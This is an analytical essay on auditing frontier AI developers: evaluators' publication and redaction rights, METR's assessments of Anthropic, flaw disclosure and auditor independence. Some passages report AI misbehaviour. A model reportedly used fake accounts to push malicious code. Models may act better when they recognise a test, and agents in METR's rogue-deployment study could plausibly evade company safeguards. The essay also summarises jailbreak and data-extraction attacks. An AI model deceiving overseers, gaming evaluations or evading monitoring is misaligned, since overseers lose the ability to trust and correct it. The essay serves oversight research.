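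Stan (2026) relays in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and what to publish. Firms new to the work had to submit their reports for its approval until they were familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It told Reuters that it usually cut confidential details and let evaluators disclose any large cuts.

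Anonymous accounts of a negotiation are better evidence of opening bids than of final terms, and the sources may want to influence the result. But Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with one of its own contracts. A week later, METR published a review that Anthropic had held the right to veto, even though the two had worked together before. Anthropic may have been describing how it behaved rather than what it had the power to do.

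### What the contracts allow

METR set out its approach to risk assessment on 14 October, the day after the Reuters report. Under its approach to transparency, METR may disclose whether a developer used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on what the developer removed.

Anthropic announced its new arrangement the next day. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto the reports of the six METR staff in its offices. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes reported. Firms that are new to Anthropic have narrower rights to publish, because it signs off on their reports. Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, is presumably one of these firms.

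The table compares these terms with others. Its sources are METR's posts about its Frontier Risk Report, METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), and OpenAI's November announcement of its four assessors.

| Published | Subject | Developer's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
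| May 2026 | Risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Approve the non-public evidence; no editorial control |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Review and edit; METR signed off the final text |
| 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's own account of misalignment risk | Veto the review or redact any part |
| 5 November 2026 | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Redact non-public information; METR may disclose this |
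| Not yet | OpenAI's four embedded assessments | Redact confidential information; ask for a delay |

These powers are a poor guide to how much readers saw. Anthropic could have stopped the October review but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. In November Anthropic had a narrower power and used it to remove most of the best evidence. There was far more to remove in November because that team had extensive internal data, while in October Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report.

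A developer's power to block publication affects what readers can conclude even from the reviews it doesn't block. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews and blocks the two most critical. The public sees eight reviews, each with a truthful note that the developer changed nothing, and can't know about the other two. Letting evaluators disclose redactions doesn't solve this unless they may also announce that a report exists and that the developer blocked it.

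Some redactions are harmless. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had removed from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of these removals affected the conclusions or tone. Sato thought such a review was reasonable because the evaluation was not meant as formal oversight. That defence is weaker for embedded evaluation, which both companies offer as a way to hold them accountable.

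### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The first large test of the new terms was METR's assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

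According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, a multiple of 1.9 would mean 19 points a year since October 2025.

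| Quantity | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement of the speed-up | about 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |
| Growth of the index, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% interval) |
| Growth of the index, other choices of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth of the index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | – |
| Share of the current speed-up due to AI | about 80% | "substantial" uncertainty |

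The 95% interval is too narrow for most purposes. It covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later pace look more impressive.

Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The figures also cover only tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, so it is uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

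### What Anthropic removed

METR had better evidence than the index, but Anthropic redacted a majority of what the team found most informative. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR used the rights it had negotiated to open the post with a redaction summary, mark important gaps where they occurred, and include a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk. It printed Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", but did not endorse this reasoning. It wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

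Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling models safely, replied on X. According to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

The most serious gap concerns the cause of the speed-up. If progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Readers can roughly check the doubling against the index, but the 80% is METR's own subjective estimate, and the public report omits most of the reasons for it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

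Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence, showed how far an expert can get with what remains. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and improvements in method. If compute grows at its old pace, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Progress in methods then rises only with the square root of labour:

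labour multiplier = (method multiplier)², so 2² = 4 and 3² = 9

Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra arrives at very roughly ten times the labour. That is close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic staff reported for their own work in informal Slack polls.

The agreement is limited evidence, because the staff voted with emoji and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the speed-up, and Anthropic redacted the support for that claim. Whether AI caused the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra reads it, meeting the threshold requires both a doubling of the pace and a plausible link to AI automating the research. The published evidence mostly supports the doubling.

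Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted, since it bears on whether the pace will keep rising. He accepted the redactions in exchange for getting the report, but suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A UK parliamentary committee has also asked for it. Legislators could read it in confidence without revealing it to Anthropic's rivals, though they would need specialists to judge whether the 80% figure is sound.

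Anthropic also influenced the assessment by dropping a planned check midway through, which no redaction would reveal. The check would have examined how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR had not reached any conclusion about this. Readers know about the check only because METR reported the cancellation.

### The case for redaction

A redaction can have better reasons behind it than sparing a company embarrassment. An audit of research speed is unusual because its evidence can also serve as instructions. A chart of which training methods produced the largest gains would help readers judge whether the speed-up is real, but it would also help every competitor copy the methods, including competitors with weaker safeguards. An evaluator who worries about the pace of AI development has reason to withhold such a chart. *Gender Shades* did not raise this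 problem. It showed vendors where their classifiers failed, and it would have been a good result if rivals had used the information to improve their own.

Security is another reason, since attackers targeted METR twice in 2026, in incidents that METR (2026) calls near-misses. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. The strictest limits information about an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it only by codename. These procedures address the concern that an evaluator will leak secrets, but they don't affect what a published report would reveal.

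The practical argument is probably the strongest. No law required Anthropic to give METR access. Without a redaction right, the company might have offered less data or none, and METR would have known less about the most important question it examined. Forced disclosure could also discourage developers from looking for risks. METR acknowledged that danger in a note on what developers should share, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary. The note proposed sharing some material only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

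It is still unclear who should decide what an audit may publish. A person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. When it does, a developer could request the same redaction for the same stated reason whether it was acting in good faith or hiding a problem.

### The case for public evidence

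Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued for the opposite priority in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra starts from the view that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and adds that companies' safety claims are too vague for an auditor to verify or disprove. The useful product of an investigation is therefore evidence that other people can interpret for themselves. They would have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they would not have to rely on its scientific judgement.

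Competitors are among the intended readers. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to exchange detailed information in private, so they learn about one another's safety practices mainly from what each publishes. Cotra also wants to bring in scientists who gain less from going faster than company staff do. Published evidence also lets others judge the evaluator. If evaluators released only a verdict, a company could hire a friendly evaluator and few people would notice.

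Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. Even so, Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret it about as well as the people who wrote it. The acceleration assessment fell well short of that standard because of Anthropic's choices, not METR's.

When Anthropic announced METR's access, it said that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" because the company could not publish everything itself. In November the public got the conclusions and a minority of the best evidence. The episode also shows why the public should not rely on a company's summary alone. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while the private version of the same report called it plausible that AI had more than doubled it overall. The discrepancy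 became public through METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published alongside the assessment.

The two cases conflict less over safety practices than over research speed. Cotra wants companies to copy each other's methods for monitoring AI agents, and a published description could help them do so. It might also help an attacker, but few people would object that it speeds up the race. Estimates of algorithmic progress are harder to handle because the evidence for them overlaps with the information a rival would need to reproduce that progress.

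Even there, a contract could stop short of permanent removal. Developers could allow ratios where they will not allow absolute figures. They could also agree that a redaction expires after, say, a year, unless they can explain why the information is still dangerous. Training methods lose their commercial value as rivals discover them, and should lose it sooner at twice the old pace. The public would still get the evidence too late to influence the decision it concerned, but other researchers could check whether METR's judgement had been good, which would help them decide how far to trust its next report.

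### Flaws found through public products

Uninvited auditors can usually publish, but often have nobody to report to. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argued that the reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI lagged far behind the reporting of flaws in software security. Researchers might post a flaw on social media, tell only one of the companies it affected, or stay silent for fear of losing their accounts.

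Under the proposal, researchers would file a standard report giving the system and version, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and the policy it violates. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of other flaws as well as conventional security bugs, and that protect people who follow the rules from legal action. A shared centre would pass each report to everyone affected, and researchers would allow a grace period before making a flaw public.

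One earlier case shows that this can work. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it output passages of its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, after the 90 days customary in software security. They needed only customer access, they named the company, and OpenAI had no say in the text.

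The deadline is harder to set when a flaw affects several developers. Also in 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues used open-weight models to compute strings of text that made those models answer forbidden requests. The strings also worked, with varying success, on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Suppose one company can block such an attack in ten days, another needs sixty, and a third ignores the warning. Publishing after ten days would expose the second company's users, and waiting for the third would mean never publishing. A single date for all three avoids both problems if they all learn of the flaw at the same time, which the shared centre is meant to ensure. No deadline fully protects people who run an open-weight model, because its maker cannot repair the copies they have downloaded.

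It's also harder to tell whether a company has fixed a flaw in a language model than in ordinary software. An attack that succeeded 40 times in 100 before an update might succeed four times in 100 afterwards. The company could truthfully announce a tenfold improvement, but an attacker would still succeed about once in every 25 tries. A useful flaw report therefore needs a measured success rate, and somebody has to repeat the measurement after the repair.

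This route has strict limits. For example, no customer could have measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because the best evidence concerned models and records that the company kept internal.

### Which parts of the 2018 procedure carry over

In 2018 the face auditors notified vendors privately and set a publication date. They published their results regardless of what the vendors had done, along with the replies they had received.

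Giving the developer advance notice is the easiest practice to carry over from the face analysis audits. An embedded evaluator could hardly avoid giving it, and a developer needs time to spot factual errors and information that would help an attacker. Researchers also have a stronger reason to delay publishing dangerous flaws than they had with gender classifiers, because criminals may use a working attack as soon as they read about it. Researchers can also publish the finding and withhold the exact prompt. Buolamwini and Gebru similarly withheld their photographs from the vendors, but they described their method well enough for IBM to rebuild the set. Readers of METR's assessment have no such way to reconstruct what Anthropic removed.

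The fixed publication date is easier to undermine. OpenAI can ask its assessors for delays, and a delay with no limit could last until the finding no longer matters. METR published one week after its team finished at Anthropic, so reviewing even very sensitive material need not take long. A contract could limit the delay to a set number of weeks and require the developer to raise all its objections in that time. If the two sides still disagreed at the deadline, the evaluator could publish with the disputed passages redacted.

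The right to publish without a company's approval is less useful to an evaluator that depends on the company for future access. Such an evaluator may soften a finding even when no contract lets the developer change it, and readers would see no sign of this. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The face auditors had less to lose, because the most a vendor could do was close an account.

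Printing the company's reply is the easiest part to keep, but current practice follows it only loosely. When Buolamwini released the first study, she presented IBM's own test results, so readers could see that the two sides had counted different things. The summary of Mythos 5.1 was a single text that METR drafted, Anthropic could edit and METR approved, so outsiders cannot tell whose staff chose a given phrase. A separate reply would let a developer dispute a finding without rewriting it. The developer could also use the reply to give a reason for each kind of redaction, whereas Anthropic gave METR's readers one reason for all of them.

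## Which developers, systems and risks are audited, and by whom

Buolamwini and Gebru chose three competing companies, one function of their products and one kind of harm, and the companies had no say in these choices. Developers of frontier models usually invite their outside evaluators. OpenAI describes its programme as "inviting external experts to test our frontier models". The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, says in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A developer that invites its evaluators can influence who they are, which of its systems they examine and for which risks.

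### Which companies have outside evaluators

METR's web page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, published between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve came out of partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and covered Chinese models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family. The list is incomplete. For example, it omits METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1 and its test of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, which appears in METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). But it shows how heavily this work has concentrated on two companies.

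The table shows the position in early December 2026, as far as public announcements reveal it.

| Developer | Embedded evaluators | Other outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, Accenture | SecureBio, the UK's AI Security Institute, METR's four-company assessment |
| OpenAI | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on limited terms | The UK institute, METR's four-company assessment |
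| Google | None announced | METR's four-company assessment; has agreed to US government reviews before release |
| Meta | None announced | METR's four-company assessment |
| xAI | None announced | Has agreed to US government reviews before release; has given METR access to models |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | None announced | METR's tests of released models, without the companies |

More companies favour embedded evaluation than practise it. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that cites supportive posts by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*,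 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, and Anthropic says it signed too. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four limited assessments as fulfilling the accord. If those assessments are enough, Google, Meta and xAI could also comply by running a few short pilots.

The Chinese open-weight developers are in some ways the easiest to audit. Auditors can examine their released models without a contract and publish their findings freely, much as the face auditors could, but cannot see how the companies use AI internally.

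### Anthropic and the UK institute

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only on 1 September 2026, without first submitting it to the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Kelly cites a *Financial Times* report that similar American organisations had received access.

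A likely reason for Anthropic's decision at the start of the month emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic declined to comment, so it is not certain that the policy explains its decision. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by 25 September Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

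On 12 October the British government announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cautioned that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

A publicly funded institute doesn't need a developer's money, but its access still depended on the developer's consent, and a request from another government could interrupt it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), which covered the UK dispute, also reported that Anthropic promised METR "wide-ranging access" on 9 September. A developer can give one evaluator access while refusing another, so a count of its evaluators would not show whom it had refused.

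### Model, product or company

An audit of the same developer can examine very different things.

| Unit | A question the audit can answer | A change it could prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Can it help someone build a weapon? | More training, or a later release |
| Product | Do the filters and default settings let the harm through? | New safeguards |
| Internal use | Could an AI agent do damage inside the company without anyone noticing? | Wider monitoring, fewer permissions |
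| Whole company | Do managers act on warnings, and is the security good enough? | New procedures, or different people in charge |

According to Brundage and colleagues, most assessments as of December 2025 covered models, and comparatively few covered safeguards or safety culture. They call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company by a sound test of one part. Suppose a company's monitoring software catches 95% of harmful actions in a test but runs on only 60% of the company's AI agents. An auditor who tested only the software would correctly report 95%, but the company would catch only 57% of harmful actions if they were spread evenly among the agents.

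METR tried a company-level assessment in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It examined whether the agents had the means to do harm, a motive to try, and an opportunity to get past the company's safeguards. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. Testing the models alone could not have shown whether they had the opportunity, because that depends on each company's safeguards. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically rather than tied to the release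 of new models.

The narrower audit can still lead more easily to changes. *Gender Shades* gave Microsoft's engineers an error rate to reduce and let outsiders measure their progress. "Plausibly had the means" is harder to turn into an engineering task, and outsiders can't check whether a company has dealt with it. Brundage and colleagues accept that single audits may be narrow, provided that together they cover a developer's AI systems, computing hardware and governance, but no one is currently responsible for making sure they do.

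### Present harms and loss of control

The harm in *Gender Shades* was easy to define, and each wrong answer concerned a particular person. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to cover a much wider field:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons development;
- unintended behaviour, from deleted files to loss of human control over AI;
- information security, including theft of a model;
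- "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or help with self-harm.

The case for starting with present harms is partly moral, because people are suffering them now, and partly practical, because an auditor can define a wrong answer, test for it through a customer account and repeat the test after the developer fixes the system. Yet embedded evaluators give these harms little attention. None of OpenAI's first four assessments is about discrimination, self-harm or emotional dependence.

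The argument for auditing loss-of-control risks first is that a sufficiently bad failure might be irreparable, so an auditor who waits for identifiable victims would be too late. Brundage and colleagues recall that the United States required approval before medicines could be sold only after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937, and they hope AI auditing can mature without a comparable disaster. Loss-of-control risks also depend on unreleased models and internal procedures, so examining them is a sensible use of scarce embedded access.

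Cotra stresses that nobody has settled how to measure them. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe, though it thinks evaluations encourage companies to try harder. An inconclusive test can do harm if a developer presents the absence of proven danger as evidence of safety. Torchbearer Community, an advocacy group, warns that outside evaluations risk shifting the burden of proof in this way.

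Misuse is somewhat easier to define but can be expensive to test. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws to test models responsibly against them. A single flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the team would be competing with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy it. By comparison, the ACLU's face recognition search of members of Congress cost $12.33. Evaluators without a wealthy backer will probably choose tests that don't require such expensive purchases.

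Both priorities are defensible, and they call for different auditors. If embedded evaluation became the only form of auditing, harms that can be detected without special access could go unaudited.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Critics say that evaluators are too close to AI companies, or that they belong to a movement with fixed views about AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too closely tied to the leading developers. It also reported that critics singled out people at METR for links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people see advanced AI as a threat to humanity.

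Some of the ties between auditors and developers are personal. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community had always been small and that people from the leading developers were well suited to evaluating models.

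That last reply has some merit. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI. TIME reports that she left in 2022 because she wanted a neutral organisation to develop evaluations and thought she could criticise more effectively from outside. Someone who has never worked on such models may not know what to look for. But people who expect to move between evaluators and developers have a reason to stay on good terms with both. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods in each direction, which would reduce this incentive but also shrink an already small pool of experts.

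Refusing payment doesn't remove an auditor's dependence on developers either. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR has been unusually open about the effect, writing in its Frontier Risk Report that the need for good working relationships influenced the project's design. Companies could leave silently at any point before approving the use of their information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company began and withdrew. METR set itself a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

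A more familiar problem is that auditors have a reason to be lenient when the companies they audit pay them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, whose auditors failed to stop a huge accounting fraud, as a warning about audit firms that depend on a few large clients. Frontier AI auditors could be even more dependent, because they have only a handful of possible clients. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, setting standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and working urgently on other ways to pay auditors.

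The open letter's minimum conditions are stricter in places. Under them, companies should not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, and payment must not depend on the findings. Anthropic's stated standard is similar, in that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. A large consultancy that also sells services built on the developer's models could find it hard to meet the letter's rule on other business.

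The ideological criticism needs a different remedy. An evaluator's beliefs may affect which risks it investigates and how it reads ambiguous evidence, even if no company pays it. Another evaluator with different beliefs can expose that effect, while a disclosure form would leave the beliefs in place. The letter therefore asks companies to embed several organisations and let them explain where they disagree. Evidence that others can check also helps, and Gebru's affiliation with Microsoft Research mattered little because anyone could repeat the test.

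Elon Musk suggested another arrangement, in which American and Chinese developers would review each other's models. The idea is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already assessed each other's systems by the end of 2025. Rivals have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them, or to go easy on each other if they expect the same in return.

Government testers avoid most of these problems. Brundage and colleagues still prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and because auditing by government alone could give one institution too much power over AI. The dispute over the UK institute supports the second reason, since a single government was able to decide which of two public bodies saw a model first.

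### Tests that models have seen or can recognise

Even an independent auditor can get a misleading result if the developer has trained on the test. With a public benchmark, this can happen by accident or on purpose, just as a face vendor could fit its classifier to published portraits. Cotra notes that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. Private tests reduce this problem but make the results harder for others to check.

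Private questions do not help if the model recognises the situation as a test. Suppose r is the share of test tasks in which a model suspects one. Then

measured rate of misbehaviour = r × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not)

If the model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it recognises as tests and 10% of the others, and it recognises 80% of the test tasks, the auditor measures a misbehaviour rate of 2.8%. If a later version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 1.45%. The model appears to have improved by almost half, although its behaviour in real work may be the same.

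During a test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute and Anthropic both found that it was the most aggressive model they had tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. These explanations imply opposite things about how safe the newer models are in use, and repeating the same test could not show which is correct.

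OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state exactly which claim a test was designed to examine and give evidence that the result is valid. For a test of behaviour, that evidence should include an estimate of how often the model recognised that it was being tested and, where the auditor can get the records, a comparison with the model's behaviour in real use.

### One test for several developers

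The face auditors ran the same photographs through every product. A similar audit of frontier AI models might test whether AI agents respect limits on what they may do. An evaluator could write 500 private tasks in office work and programming. In each task, the agent would be unable to finish by the permitted method but could finish by a forbidden one, such as using a colleague's password found in a shared file. Every model would get the same tasks, instructions, tools, time limit and computing budget, and would be tested in the same week. Graders would judge the records without knowing which model had produced them.

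Each company would still have something to dispute.

| Developer | A possible objection |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The test used the wrong model, since the version for approved partners has looser safeguards than the one for the public |
| OpenAI | The shared agent software left out protections that its own software gives to customers |
| Google | A newer version had replaced the tested one by the time the results appeared |
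| DeepSeek | The evaluator ran a downloaded copy with settings the company would not have chosen |

These objections resemble Amazon's in 2019, and some would be fair. OpenAI describes a comparison as a test of models "under equivalent conditions", which need not mean identical ones. A common set of tools could put a model trained to use different ones at a disadvantage. The evaluator could answer most of these objections by running each model in both the common software and the developer's recommended set-up, and publishing both results. It could also repeat the test just before publication.

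Suppose model A takes the forbidden route in 15 of the 500 tasks and model B in 25. The rates are 3% and 5%, but the 95% interval for the difference is about 2.4 percentage points either way, so the difference is not statistically significant. Now suppose A abandoned 250 of the tasks before it could take the forbidden route, while B got that far in every task. Among the tasks where the model could have taken the route, A's rate is 6% and B's is still 5%. IBM's discarded labels raised the same problem in 2018. A fair report would give both rates for each model and the number of tasks it abandoned.

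### Do rankings still put pressure on companies?

The main public ranking of AI developers comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. A panel of experts grades each company on matters such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). eWeek adds that the scores are not a certification of how safely any model performs.

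The Future of Life Institute deliberately uses rivalry between companies in its index. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) told companies how to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", and advised Anthropic to publish a full whistleblowing policy "to match OpenAI's". There are signs that companies respond. Cumming (2025) announced that, in the following edition, five leading developers took part in the index's survey for the first time. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published in December, found that xAI and Meta had moved towards structured safety frameworks and that more companies had arranged outside evaluations, though it called the external reviews "far from independent". By summer 2026 Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth.

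But xAI fell from fourth to seventh over the same period, despite having been named and graded. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). As with the face vendors, there is no comparison group of similar, ungraded companies to show what would have happened without the index. Laws and public incidents were also affecting these companies.

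This pattern may arise because naming rivals works best when the requested change takes little effort or helps sell the product. Microsoft could advertise a more accurate classifier, and a developer can answer a survey in a few days. But a company that keeps a promise to pause may fall behind its rivals, so competition discourages the change the auditor wants.

The index also lacks the evidence from inside companies that would make its grades most informative. METR has had such evidence from four companies but avoided comparing them. A common test of agents could provide part of the missing comparison. Customers who give an agent access to their email and files have good reason to care whether it respects limits, so a developer could advertise a good result. They have much less reason to choose a product by how well its maker supervises the agents it uses internally, so a published ranking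 would probably do little by itself to reduce that risk.

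## What obliges a developer to act on a finding

A company can ignore an unflattering ranking. To oblige it to respond, a rule has to specify which results count as a failure, who must act and by when, and what happens if they don't. Washington State's facial recognition law does part of this by giving vendors 90 days to act on a bad test result. California's and New York's frontier AI laws set no similar deadline for developers to act on an outside evaluator's findings.

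### Lessons from other kinds of audit

Birhane and colleagues found that AI audits seldom have consequences, even when consequences include changes in company policy, product recalls and redesigns, new standards, and bans. They counted only studies that examined a specific target and aimed, at least implicitly, to hold someone to account, so abstract research on fairness does not explain the poor record. Their choice of venues may partly explain it, because the academic studies came from computing conferences held between 2018 and 2022, where researchers mainly address one another. They link an audit's effect to its institutional setting as well as its design and method. *Gender Shades* fits that account, since journalists, shareholders and legislators all had uses for its figures.

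Other industries have been conducting audits for much longer. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho compared 13 audit systems, from nursing home inspections to the certification of organic food. In 12 of them the auditor can recommend or make changes, but only four require the audit to be public. The face analysis auditors, by contrast, could publish all their findings but could not require developers to act on them.

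All 13 systems give auditors some access to confidential information. Raji, Xu and colleagues consider the lack of such access the greatest weakness of AI auditing. They also describe companies using the law against outsiders. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. Raji, Xu and colleagues propose an oversight board that would vet auditors, arrange controlled access for them and set rules of conduct, which could also limit auditors' legal liability.

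Raji, Xu and colleagues also want auditors to be accredited. Auditors are accredited in every system they studied where the audited company chooses and pays a third-party auditor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can withdraw accreditation from an auditor who approves a food supplier later linked to an outbreak. The researchers would open accreditation to journalists, law firms and campaigners as well as academics. They prefer accreditation to government licensing, which tends to reduce the supply of auditors without clearly improving their work.

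Auditors also need to know where to look. Raji, Xu and colleagues suggest a national system for reporting harm by algorithms, similar to the FDA's database of adverse reactions to drugs. Complaints can be informative. Those about nursing homes predicted how the homes would do at later inspections. But complaints can also be skewed. For example, residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to tell their city about bad streets. A public system would also do little about a model that a developer uses only internally, because the witnesses all work for the company. In that case, the company itself needs a duty to report.

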